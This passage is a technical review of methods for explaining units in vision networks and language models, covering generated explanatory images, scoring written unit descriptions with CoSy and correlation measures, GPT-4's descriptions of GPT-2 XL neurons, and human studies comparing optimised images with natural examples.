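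Because the map is linear, raising unit i by δ moves the style code by δ times the i-th column of A, whatever the image. The sequence therefore shows the change in style that usually accompanies a change in the unit when the other units stay the same. It does not directly show what excites the unit, and the new image may not produce the activation that the researchers set. The method also works only on generated images so far, and according to Wehrheim and colleagues it does not carry over to vision transformers.

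### What the generator adds

A prompt or code determines only part of an image, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever tended to appear alongside that part in the training images. The optimiser tends to leave in details that do not affect the activation. The finished image therefore mixes things that excite the unit with things that don't, and both look equally real. A reader cannot conclude that the unit responds to something just because it appears in the sample.

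Nguyen and colleagues had argued almost the opposite. They wrote that if a natural example shows a lawn mower on grass, it is unclear whether the neuron responds to the grass, but grass in a synthesised image makes this more likely. Suppose that one unit's activation is 8 for a lawn mower with or without grass, while another's is 8 with grass and 2 without it. A generator that puts lawn mowers on grass by default could produce the same picture for both units. An optimiser that starts from noise and changes pixels would at least start without grass, and adding it would not raise the first unit's activation.

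The age reports contain a likely example of the problem. According to the report for the biased classifier's older class, the model predominantly features youthful characteristics. A classifier that separates people in their fifties from people in their twenties is unlikely to have learned that. More plausibly, Stable Diffusion tends to generate young faces, or the language model misinterpreted the captions.

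Nguyen and colleagues tested the influence of their generator. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colours for another, and blurred them for the third. The same generator then produced scrambled, miscoloured or blurred images for the altered classes and mostly normal ones for the rest, so the differences must have come from the networks.

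This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but it doesn't settle the question about the grass. It also shows that the 2016 generator could produce very unnatural images under strong enough optimisation. A modern diffusion model might have kept the images more natural, which would have obscured what the networks had learned.

Carnemolla and colleagues tried a different check. They started DEXTER with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the average score barely changed (76.8 against 75.4). The search can evidently recover from a bad start. But both conditions used the same Stable Diffusion model, so the check doesn't show what that model adds to every image.

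One reply to the objection is to show many samples per unit. If twenty images of lawn mowers have grass in common but differ in everything else, the grass seems to matter to the unit. Showing more samples helps to rule out details that vary at random, but not those the generator always adds. The reader also needs to know how often grass appears without steering. If the generator puts grass in 60 per cent of its ordinary pictures of lawn mowers, the chance of grass in all twenty would be about 1 in 27,000, whereas twelve out of twenty is the expected number. Samples from a single prompt or starting point may also miss a unit's other meanings.

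Counterfactual pairs address this problem better. The two images of the crab share nearly everything except the sand, so whatever the generator added to both can't explain the difference in activation. But one edit can change several things at once. Removing sand may also change the colour and texture of the background, just as the snout and ears change together in *Linking in Style*. And if the mask protects the crab from editing, the pair can't show whether the neuron also responds to claws. Each pair covers only small variations on one photograph, but within that range it distinguishes the features that cause the activation from those that merely accompany them better than a single sample can.

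A readable prompt shows what the optimiser specified. If the prompt is "lake" and the image also contains a boat, the boat probably came from Stable Diffusion. DiffExplainer and DiG-IN provide no such record. But the classifier processes pixels, not the prompt, so the boat may still have raised the activation, and the optimiser may have selected "lake" because Stable Diffusion draws boats on lakes. Words also fail to capture much of what units detect. DEXTER would have trouble expressing the diagonal composition of feature 9984 in a prompt, even though Stable Diffusion can produce it.

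None of these replies deals with what the generator cannot produce, since extra samples, paired samples and prompted samples all come from the same limited range. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that DiG-IN may miss concepts Stable Diffusion has not learned, though they did not notice this in their evaluations. They do show a milder failure: Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of dog and generated a person, which the optimisation could not turn into the right dog. A reader who doesn't already know what to expect could not notice such a gap.

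If pixel-level optimisation reaches a much higher activation than any sample, the unit may respond to something outside the generator's range, but the optimised image may also just be adversarial. Real photographs are more useful for checking what the samples do show. When Augustin and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers disagreed, they found that a CLIP-based classifier labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". They then retrieved real photographs of spoons on wooden tables from a large web collection, and these caused the same mistake. The classifier also assigned pictures of a bar in outer space to the keyboard class "space bar", but the search returned only a few suitable images for this stranger error.

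## Testing a written description against the unit

A written description of a unit implies how the unit will respond to inputs nobody has examined yet, so researchers can test it much as Augustin and colleagues tested the "wooden spoon" error. If a unit detects dogs, it should activate when the input shows a dog and not otherwise.

These two requirements are called sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the description that make the unit fire. Specificity is the share of inputs not fitting the description that do not make it fire. A related figure, recall, is the share of inputs making the unit fire that fit the description.

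Suppose that 1,000 photographs include 300 of animals, that 100 of those show dogs, and that 10 of the dogs are poodles. A unit fires for every dog and for nothing else. Three descriptions of it would score as follows:

| Description | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 33% | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| "poodle" | 100% | 91% | 10% | 0.30 |

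"Animal" is too broad and "poodle" too narrow, but each gets a perfect score on at least one measure. "Poodle" misses 90 of the 100 photographs that make the unit fire, but specificity barely reflects this because most photographs contain no dog. The last column shows the correlation, over all 1,000 photographs, between whether the unit fires and whether the description fits. This correlation is lower for both bad descriptions.

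A study that shows people a unit's strongest examples and asks whether a description fits them measures only recall, so a description as broad as "animal" would score very well even if the unit responds only to some animals.

### Generating images from the description

CoSy tests a description by generating images from it with a text-to-image model, which is Stable Diffusion XL in most experiments. The network then processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually from the validation split of its training dataset. If the unit is a channel, CoSy averages its activations over all positions to get one number per image.

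It compares the two groups of numbers in two ways. Let a₁ to aₙ be the activations for the control photographs and b₁ to bₘ those for the generated images. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more:

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n · m)

A value of 1 means that every generated image beats every control photograph, and 0.5 is what chance would produce. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures the size of the gap in standard deviations of the control activations:

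MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

If the control activations are 0, 1, 2 and 5 and the generated images produce 3 and 4, the generated image has the higher activation in six of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The mean activation is 3.5 for the generated images and 2 for the controls. The controls' standard deviation is about 2.16, so the MAD is (3.5 − 2) / 2.16, or about 0.69.

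*CoSy* first tests the procedure on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct description of each neuron is its class name. The correct names scored an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names scored 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images activated the output neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The procedure evidently works for things like coffee mugs, which a text-to-image model can generate easily.

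The main comparison covers 50 neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. It includes MILAN, which captions the regions that activate a unit; CLIP-Dissect, which picks a word from a list; and INVERT (2023), which picks a label from an annotated dataset. The table gives the average AUC, with the MAD in brackets.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
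| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

INVERT leads on AUC in four networks and ties in one, but it also chooses its labels by AUC, so this test favours it. CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD in five of the six. These results make it hard to rank either method above the other. MILAN is clearly behind both and often close to chance.

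*CoSy* also compares descriptions across the layers of a ResNet18, from the first block to the output. Every method scores lower in the earlier layers, and the drop is clearer in MAD than in AUC. MILAN and FALCON, another method with free vocabulary, stay near an AUC of 0.5.

### When the generator gets the concept wrong

A low CoSy score can mean that the description is wrong or that the text-to-image model failed to depict it. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", and it is unclear what an image of "similar patterns" should look like. *CoSy* acknowledges that such phrases probably account for much of MILAN's poor result, but argues that a description is poor if nobody can picture it.

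A low score is fair for "nothing" but not for every abstract phrase. A person can understand MILAN's caption about the top boundaries of horizontal objects and check it against a photograph, but a text-to-image model would probably produce a shelf or a table, along with many other things. Units in early layers often have descriptions like this, so their low scores don't show how much of the problem lies in the descriptions and how much in the images. Stable Diffusion and CLIP-Dissect both rely on CLIP, which may also make CLIP-Dissect's labels unusually easy to depict.

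The wording of the prompt matters too. Prompts asking for a close-up worked well for a dataset of objects, while "photo of" worked better for scenes. *CoSy* suggests checking whether the text-to-image model's training data contained the concept. A more direct check would be for people to look at the generated images before anyone interprets the score.

A description that omits half of what a unit does can get a nearly perfect CoSy score, because CoSy generates images only of what the description mentions and so mainly tests sensitivity. If someone described the cat-and-car unit 4e:55 as "cat faces", the generated cats would excite it. If 2 per cent of the control photographs showed cars that excited it just as strongly, the AUC would fall by only about 0.01.

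### Correlation over the whole probing dataset

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, presents a unified framework for comparing the measures used to test descriptions, with sanity checks that a measure should pass. According to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which applies the framework, the usual crowdsourced study in effect measures recall. Such a study ignores weaker activations and doesn't check whether everything that fits the description makes the unit fire. Pearson correlation over the whole probing dataset passes the sanity checks.

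*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), by the same four researchers, revises that paper. The unit's activation on photograph i is aᵢ, and the label cᵢ is 1 if the described concept is present and 0 if not. Subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives āᵢ and c̄ᵢ. The correlation is the average of āᵢ · c̄ᵢ over all photographs. It uses the activations themselves, so it also needs no threshold for deciding when the unit "fires".

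A unit's activations are easy to compute, but people have to label which photographs contain the described concept. Having three raters label each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. Labelling a random sample is cheaper but often useless, because the sample may contain no examples of a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has only about a one-in-six chance of including any.

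The researchers therefore choose photographs that are likely to affect the result. Ideally, they would pick each photograph with a probability proportional to the size of āᵢ · c̄ᵢ, but cᵢ is what they are trying to measure, so they use an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does. They make a fifth of the selection at random so that every photograph has some chance of being picked. They then correct for the uneven selection by giving a photograph that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample a tenth of the weight.

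This works best where SigLIP recognises the concept well. For concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, the correlation estimated from 180 photographs had an average error of 9 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for random sampling. *Beyond Top Activations* reports in its supplement that the two errors were practically the same, at about 27 per cent, for concepts SigLIP detected hardly better than chance.

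Rater error is the second difficulty. In a trial on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, raters were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. At that rate, a single rater would wrongly mark about 11,500 of the 49,950 photographs without the concept as containing it, far more than the 50 that do. A majority vote of three raters would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

The remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present, for instance 5 per cent. If two of three raters tick the photograph, the odds rise by a factor of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and the probability becomes 15 per cent. A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. If all three tick it, the probability is about 66 per cent. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP's estimate is 60 per cent, two ticks out of three raise it to 83 per cent, so the choice of prior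 can matter as much as the raters.

Selecting the photographs cut the number needed about 13-fold, and the Bayesian calculation cut the number of ratings about threefold. Together they reduced the cost of testing 1,000 descriptions about fortyfold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The first version of the paper claimed a 150-fold saving, based on a rater error of 13 per cent measured on five neurons. The new estimate uses ten neurons. With the chosen budget of 180 photographs and three raters, the researchers still expect a description's estimated correlation to be off by 20 to 25 per cent.

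### Linear Explanations and four other methods

An automatic test using SigLIP's labels first narrowed eight versions of the description methods to five. MILAN came last on both networks in this test too. Because the test uses real photographs, the text-to-image model can't be the only reason for MILAN's poor result in CoSy, though SigLIP may also handle "similar patterns" poorly.

The raters then judged descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and another 100 in a vision transformer. *Beyond Top Activations* gives these average correlations, with a fixed prior of 5 per cent and with SigLIP's prior:

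| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in all four columns. The method normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but in this study it was limited to one concept. The researchers think it did best because it is the only method of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations instead of just the strongest.

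Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The version tested here chooses its concepts using labels from SigLIP, and a model of the same family supplied the prior in two of the columns. With the fixed prior, the difference from CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, left the order almost unchanged, but this is hardly an independent check. A different kind of test gives the result some support. The researchers used the descriptions to find the ResNet-50 neuron that best matched each class of another dataset, then measured how well that neuron detected the class. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average AUC was 0.79 for Linear Explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect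 tied.

Describe-and-Dissect's place at the bottom of the table is more surprising, because workers who saw only the ten images that most strongly activated a neuron clearly preferred its descriptions. Over the whole dataset, it does no better than CLIP-Dissect and usually worse. The researchers attribute this to uneven quality and to descriptions that fit the most strongly activating images too closely. MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments, wrote some of the best descriptions but sometimes gave only "Undetermined Selectivity". It would need about 255 hours to describe the whole ResNet-50 layer, whereas CLIP-Dissect takes five minutes. Neither language-model method ran in its original form, since Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect and a newer GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V in MAIA.

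All the correlations are low, but a description that scores 0.2 can still be informative. Suppose a unit fires for 40 of the 50 photographs of lizards in the dataset and for 1 per cent of the other 49,950. The correlation is about 0.24, even though the unit is 80 times as likely to fire for a lizard as for anything else. But only about 7 per cent of the photographs that make it fire show lizards, so the description "lizards" tells a reader little about why the unit fired on a given occasion.

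Some of the shortfall comes from the units. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept can cover. By contrast, a neuron in the vision transformer seems to respond only to mountain goats, and its description scored above 0.5. Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, who agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.19 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). Non-expert raters may also favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. The researchers expect language-model methods to do better on the features of sparse autoencoders, but they didn't test this.

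### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

The same gap between the strongest activations and the rest had already appeared in language models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the top-scoring descriptions, about 1,700 by their count, which had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test.

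For each description, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence containing each one, to test whether the neuron fires when the description holds. Manual checks found more than 95 per cent of these sentences valid. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fires, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

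The neuron fired for 64 per cent of the examples that fit its description, a figure that Huang and colleagues call precision but that is sensitivity in the terms used above. Recall was 50 per cent, so half of the passages that made the neuron fire did not fit its description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information.

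OpenAI's score did not indicate which of these 300 were better, as its correlation with a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how OpenAI computed the score, using five excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only for 2000. The score reflects the mistake only if one of the random excerpts contains 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5 per cent, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score. When the test examples are based on the description instead, about half of them contain 2001 and the mistake is obvious.

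Their other test changed the network's internal values to check whether it uses the neuron as described. Given "The year after 2023 is", the network continues with 2024. The researchers ran it on that sentence again, but replaced a neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They used several such tasks, including verb tenses, unit conversion and the capitals of countries, and changed groups of neurons in a layer as well as single ones.

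Choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except when the descriptions were about numbers, which did better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by this criterion accounted for 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. That fifth still contains hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

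This last result limits what the test shows about the descriptions. If no single neuron can change the answer, even a perfectly accurate description of one would fail the test. The comparison with neurons chosen by their activations is stronger evidence against the descriptions, because it shows that the layers contained useful neurons the descriptions did not identify.

Vague wording also made the descriptions hard to test. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta, and testing the description requires deciding. Huang and colleagues recommend writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, and Boggust and colleagues later took a step towards this with structured descriptions.

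These figures concern a model from 2019 and descriptions from 2023, so they don't measure how well current language models describe current networks. Researchers have since moved largely from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, but scores remain hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that most evaluations still score a one-sentence explanation by simulation. A low score may then be due to the feature, the explanation or the model making the predictions, just as a low CoSy score may be due to the image generator.

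### Discarding descriptions that fail

A test can also be part of the method that writes the description. Describe-and-Dissect used generated images to choose among five candidate descriptions, but it always kept one of them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows for the possibility that a neuron has no clear meaning or that a candidate is wrong.

The method works on neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. For each neuron, it first divides the activation that only 1 per cent of photographs exceed by the median activation. If the ratio is too low, the neuron does not respond to anything in particular, and the method leaves it out. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, crops them to the region where it fires, and sorts the crops into clusters in case the neuron is polysemantic. CLIP proposes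 two concepts from a fixed list for each cluster. Stable Diffusion then generates images of each concept, and the method measures how reliably these images activate the neuron.

The photographs that most strongly activated neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated images of curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98, but those of beards only 0.26, so the beards probably appeared in the photographs because dogs with curly coats tend to have them. Features that often appear together in photographs, such as animals and grass, are hard to separate. Generated images solve this problem here because they can show a beard without the coat.

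On a ResNet-50, the concepts that Ji and colleagues' method produced had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of words and 51 per cent for Describe-and-Dissect. But the method uses the activation rate to reject concepts, so it is bound to do well on that measure. The output layer offers a fairer comparison because the right answers are known there, and the advantage disappears. With the list of common words, the CLIP similarity to the correct class names was 0.791 for the new method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With Broden's labels, it was 0.785 for the new method and 0.794 for CLIP-Dissect.

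In the first step, Ji and colleagues aim to exclude neurons that contribute nothing to the network's decisions, but the ratio only shows that a neuron responds much more strongly to some photographs than to most. The activation rate starts from the concept, so it shares CoSy's bias towards narrow descriptions. For a neuron that responds to all dogs, "poodle" would pass with a rate near 100 per cent. The clusters help only if the 20 strongest photographs happen to include other breeds.

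## Form and what people learn from it

All these tests compare a description with the unit. They don't show what a person learns from reading the description, or whether a picture would have taught that person more. Researchers can test this by giving people an explanation and then a task that is hard to do well without some idea of what the unit responds to. The largest experiments of this kind use two forms of picture, optimised images and natural examples.

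### Choosing the image that excites the unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict how channels of InceptionV1 would respond to new photographs. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel, and on the other, nine that excited it as little as possible. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that excited it strongly. In some trials the reference images were generated with the 2017 Fourier method of feature visualisation, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet.

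Ten participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised reference images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72 per cent for optimised images and 91 per cent for photographs. People therefore learned something from optimised images, but they learned more from photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. The size of that difference is less certain, since it nearly doubled from one experiment to the next.

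Participants who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than lay people, so lack of expertise does not explain the gap. An unlucky choice of channels does not explain it either, because channels picked for being easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

A more serious objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is a good reason for testing on photographs, but participants may still have matched colours and textures without forming any idea of what the channel detects. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer. A high score in this task shows that the references help people predict a response, but not that they could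 explain the prediction.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Natural examples are supposed to be weakest at distinguishing the features that excite a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. If an optimised image contains only things that raise the activation, it should help people see which part of a photograph matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim.

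The researchers made two copies of each photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. For a unit that detects dogs' eyes, this would probably be the copy with the eyes visible. Each of five groups of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference, and two of the researchers also did the task under all five conditions.

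| Reference images | Correct, crowdworkers | Correct, two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine natural examples | 67% | 73% |
| Five natural examples and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Natural examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Photographs had lost their advantage, at least among the crowdworkers, and now helped about as much as optimised images. Each kind of reference raised accuracy by only six or seven points over having none. Zimmermann and colleagues also computed how well some simple strategies would do without references. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would be right 63 per cent of the time, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square covered the patch with less contrast.

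These results are evidence against the claim that optimised images show people what causes an activation. They are weaker evidence that the two forms are equally good, because the task is crude. A large square can cover several features at once, and in some pairs the two copies differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger, so a test with clearer cases might have shown that one form works better than the other.

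### The same choice in nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two new photographs on a much larger scale. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. They mainly wanted to know whether larger and newer networks are easier to understand, and found that they are not. With natural examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

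Natural examples beat optimised images in every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test optimised images for the vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for those models. For the other networks they used the 2017 method, whose settings other researchers had worked out mainly on GoogLeNet. They adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each unit, but could not revisit every choice.

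Some of the gap may therefore be due to this method rather than to optimised images as such. One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and its optimised images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that noise like that in adversarial examples spoils many visualisations. MACO also helped people in the tests by Fel and colleagues where the Fourier method did not. But even for the robust ResNet-50, natural examples were still far more helpful than optimised images.

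The units that people understood well from photographs were often not the ones they understood well from optimised images. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. In the experiment with covered photographs, people did no better with both forms together than with either alone, even though each form might have helped where the other failed.

All of these figures come from easy cases, in which the two photographs came from opposite ends of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy fell dramatically with less extreme photographs. A score of 80 per cent is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a typical level of understanding.

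### Guessing by elimination

The design has another problem, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined in a control experiment. If the images that excite a unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, a participant can correctly choose the other photograph without any idea of what the unit detects. The participant has learned only that the unit is not a corn detector.

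The researchers repeated trials for two networks from the 2023 study, keeping the least exciting photographs but replacing the most exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have been right half the time if elimination didn't help. They were right in 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

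The earlier scores therefore overstate what people had learned about the units, and by different amounts for different networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline. Another way to correct the scores is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, since ResNet-50's higher baseline leaves it less room to improve. ResNet-50 gains 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gains about 26 of a possible 46, which is about 57 per cent in both cases. It is safer to conclude that the old scores can't be used to rank these two networks.

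The control also affects the comparison between photographs and optimised images. In each trial, the least exciting images were the same type as the references, either photographs or optimised images. People can probably recognise corn more easily in a photograph, so elimination may have helped them more in the photograph trials. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

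Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly exciting image and none of the least exciting ones, which made elimination of this kind impossible. People were still right more often with a photograph (73 per cent) than with an optimised image (64 per cent). With nine images of each type, the score rose by 18 points for photographs but only by 8 for optimised images. Natural examples therefore keep their lead in this task, but elimination may account for part of it.

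### Pointing at a feature and putting it into words

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

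The units were sparse autoencoder features, selected because they mattered for classifying particular photographs. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image and the nine photographs that activated it most, each with a heatmap showing where the feature fired. After excluding people who failed attention checks or practice trials, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

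In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to fire. The score depends on a heatmap of that photograph, which the participants did not see. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let m be the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

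Suppose a feature fires in a small region, so that 80 per cent of the pixels are below average and m is 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 95 per cent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.2, or about 0.88. A click on one hotter than 60 per cent scores about 0.38.

A score of 0.5 means a click landed on a spot of average heat. Colin and colleagues call this the chance level, but random clicks do not always average 0.5. In the example, four fifths of random clicks would land on below-average heat and score 0.25 on average, while the rest would average 0.75, giving 0.35 overall. The scale therefore penalises compact features more than spread-out ones. It also does not correct for people who click on the main object, and a strategy of that kind did better than chance in the experiment with covered photographs.

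In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they cropped the nine photographs to the area where the feature fired most and used CLIP to measure how similar the description was to these crops. Descriptions paired with the wrong features scored about 0.19. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

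| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking score, out of 100 | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement, although the foundation models are better classifiers. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first but ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The advantage of training on labelled images is therefore less certain for the smaller network, ViT-S.

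People could mostly describe the features of the same networks whose features they could locate. The clicking score correlated with both plausibility (0.84, p = 0.036) and agreement (0.82, p = 0.046). With only six networks, these correlations are only just significant, and they need not hold for individual features. Colin and colleagues show some features that people located well but described badly, and others that they described well but couldn't locate.

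Both scores correlated strongly with how compact a network's features were, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for plausibility. A feature is compact if its activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. This gives people something definite to look at, but when a feature fires over half the image, they have to guess what the whole area has in common. How well people understand a feature may therefore depend as much on the feature itself as on the form of the explanation.

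People's confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (rank correlation 0.34) and agreement (0.30). They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement of the six. If people had been asked only whether an explanation seemed clear, DINOv2 could easily have ranked first.

This study can't rank the forms, because every participant saw the optimised MACO image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. Someone who clicked the right spot may have learned everything from the heatmaps and ignored the MACO image. The plausibility score compares a sentence only with the photographs that activate the feature most, a weakness it shares with people's ratings of written descriptions.

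### Text against drawings of a graph

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares words and pictures directly, but for a different kind of network. A graph neural network processes data made up of nodes and links, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. It might sort the papers by topic, using the text of each paper and the topics of the papers it is linked to. The usual way to explain a class is to draw a subgraph, a small group of linked nodes typical of that class.

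GnnXemplar uses the network's activations to find nodes that are typical of a class. A language model then proposes a rule that separates the nodes similar to a typical node from the others, tests the rule against the network's predictions, and revises it. The reader gets the rule in plain English. For example, one artificial graph contains groups of five nodes arranged like a house. The rule for nodes outside these houses is that they have at least six neighbours outside the houses and at most two inside them.

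Sixty people with a background in computer science or engineering saw five pairs of explanations, each made up of a text and a drawing, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. Forty-five of the 60 chose text more often than drawings, so a few people with a strong preference for text can't account for the result. The preference for text was weaker, at 36 to 24, and not statistically significant in one pair where the drawing was deliberately small and simple.

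Armgaan and colleagues tried to give the text and drawings in their survey the same content. Their rules normally mention properties of the nodes, such as keywords in a paper, which a drawing can't easily show. They generated the survey's rules without these properties, so both the text and the drawings described only the links between nodes.

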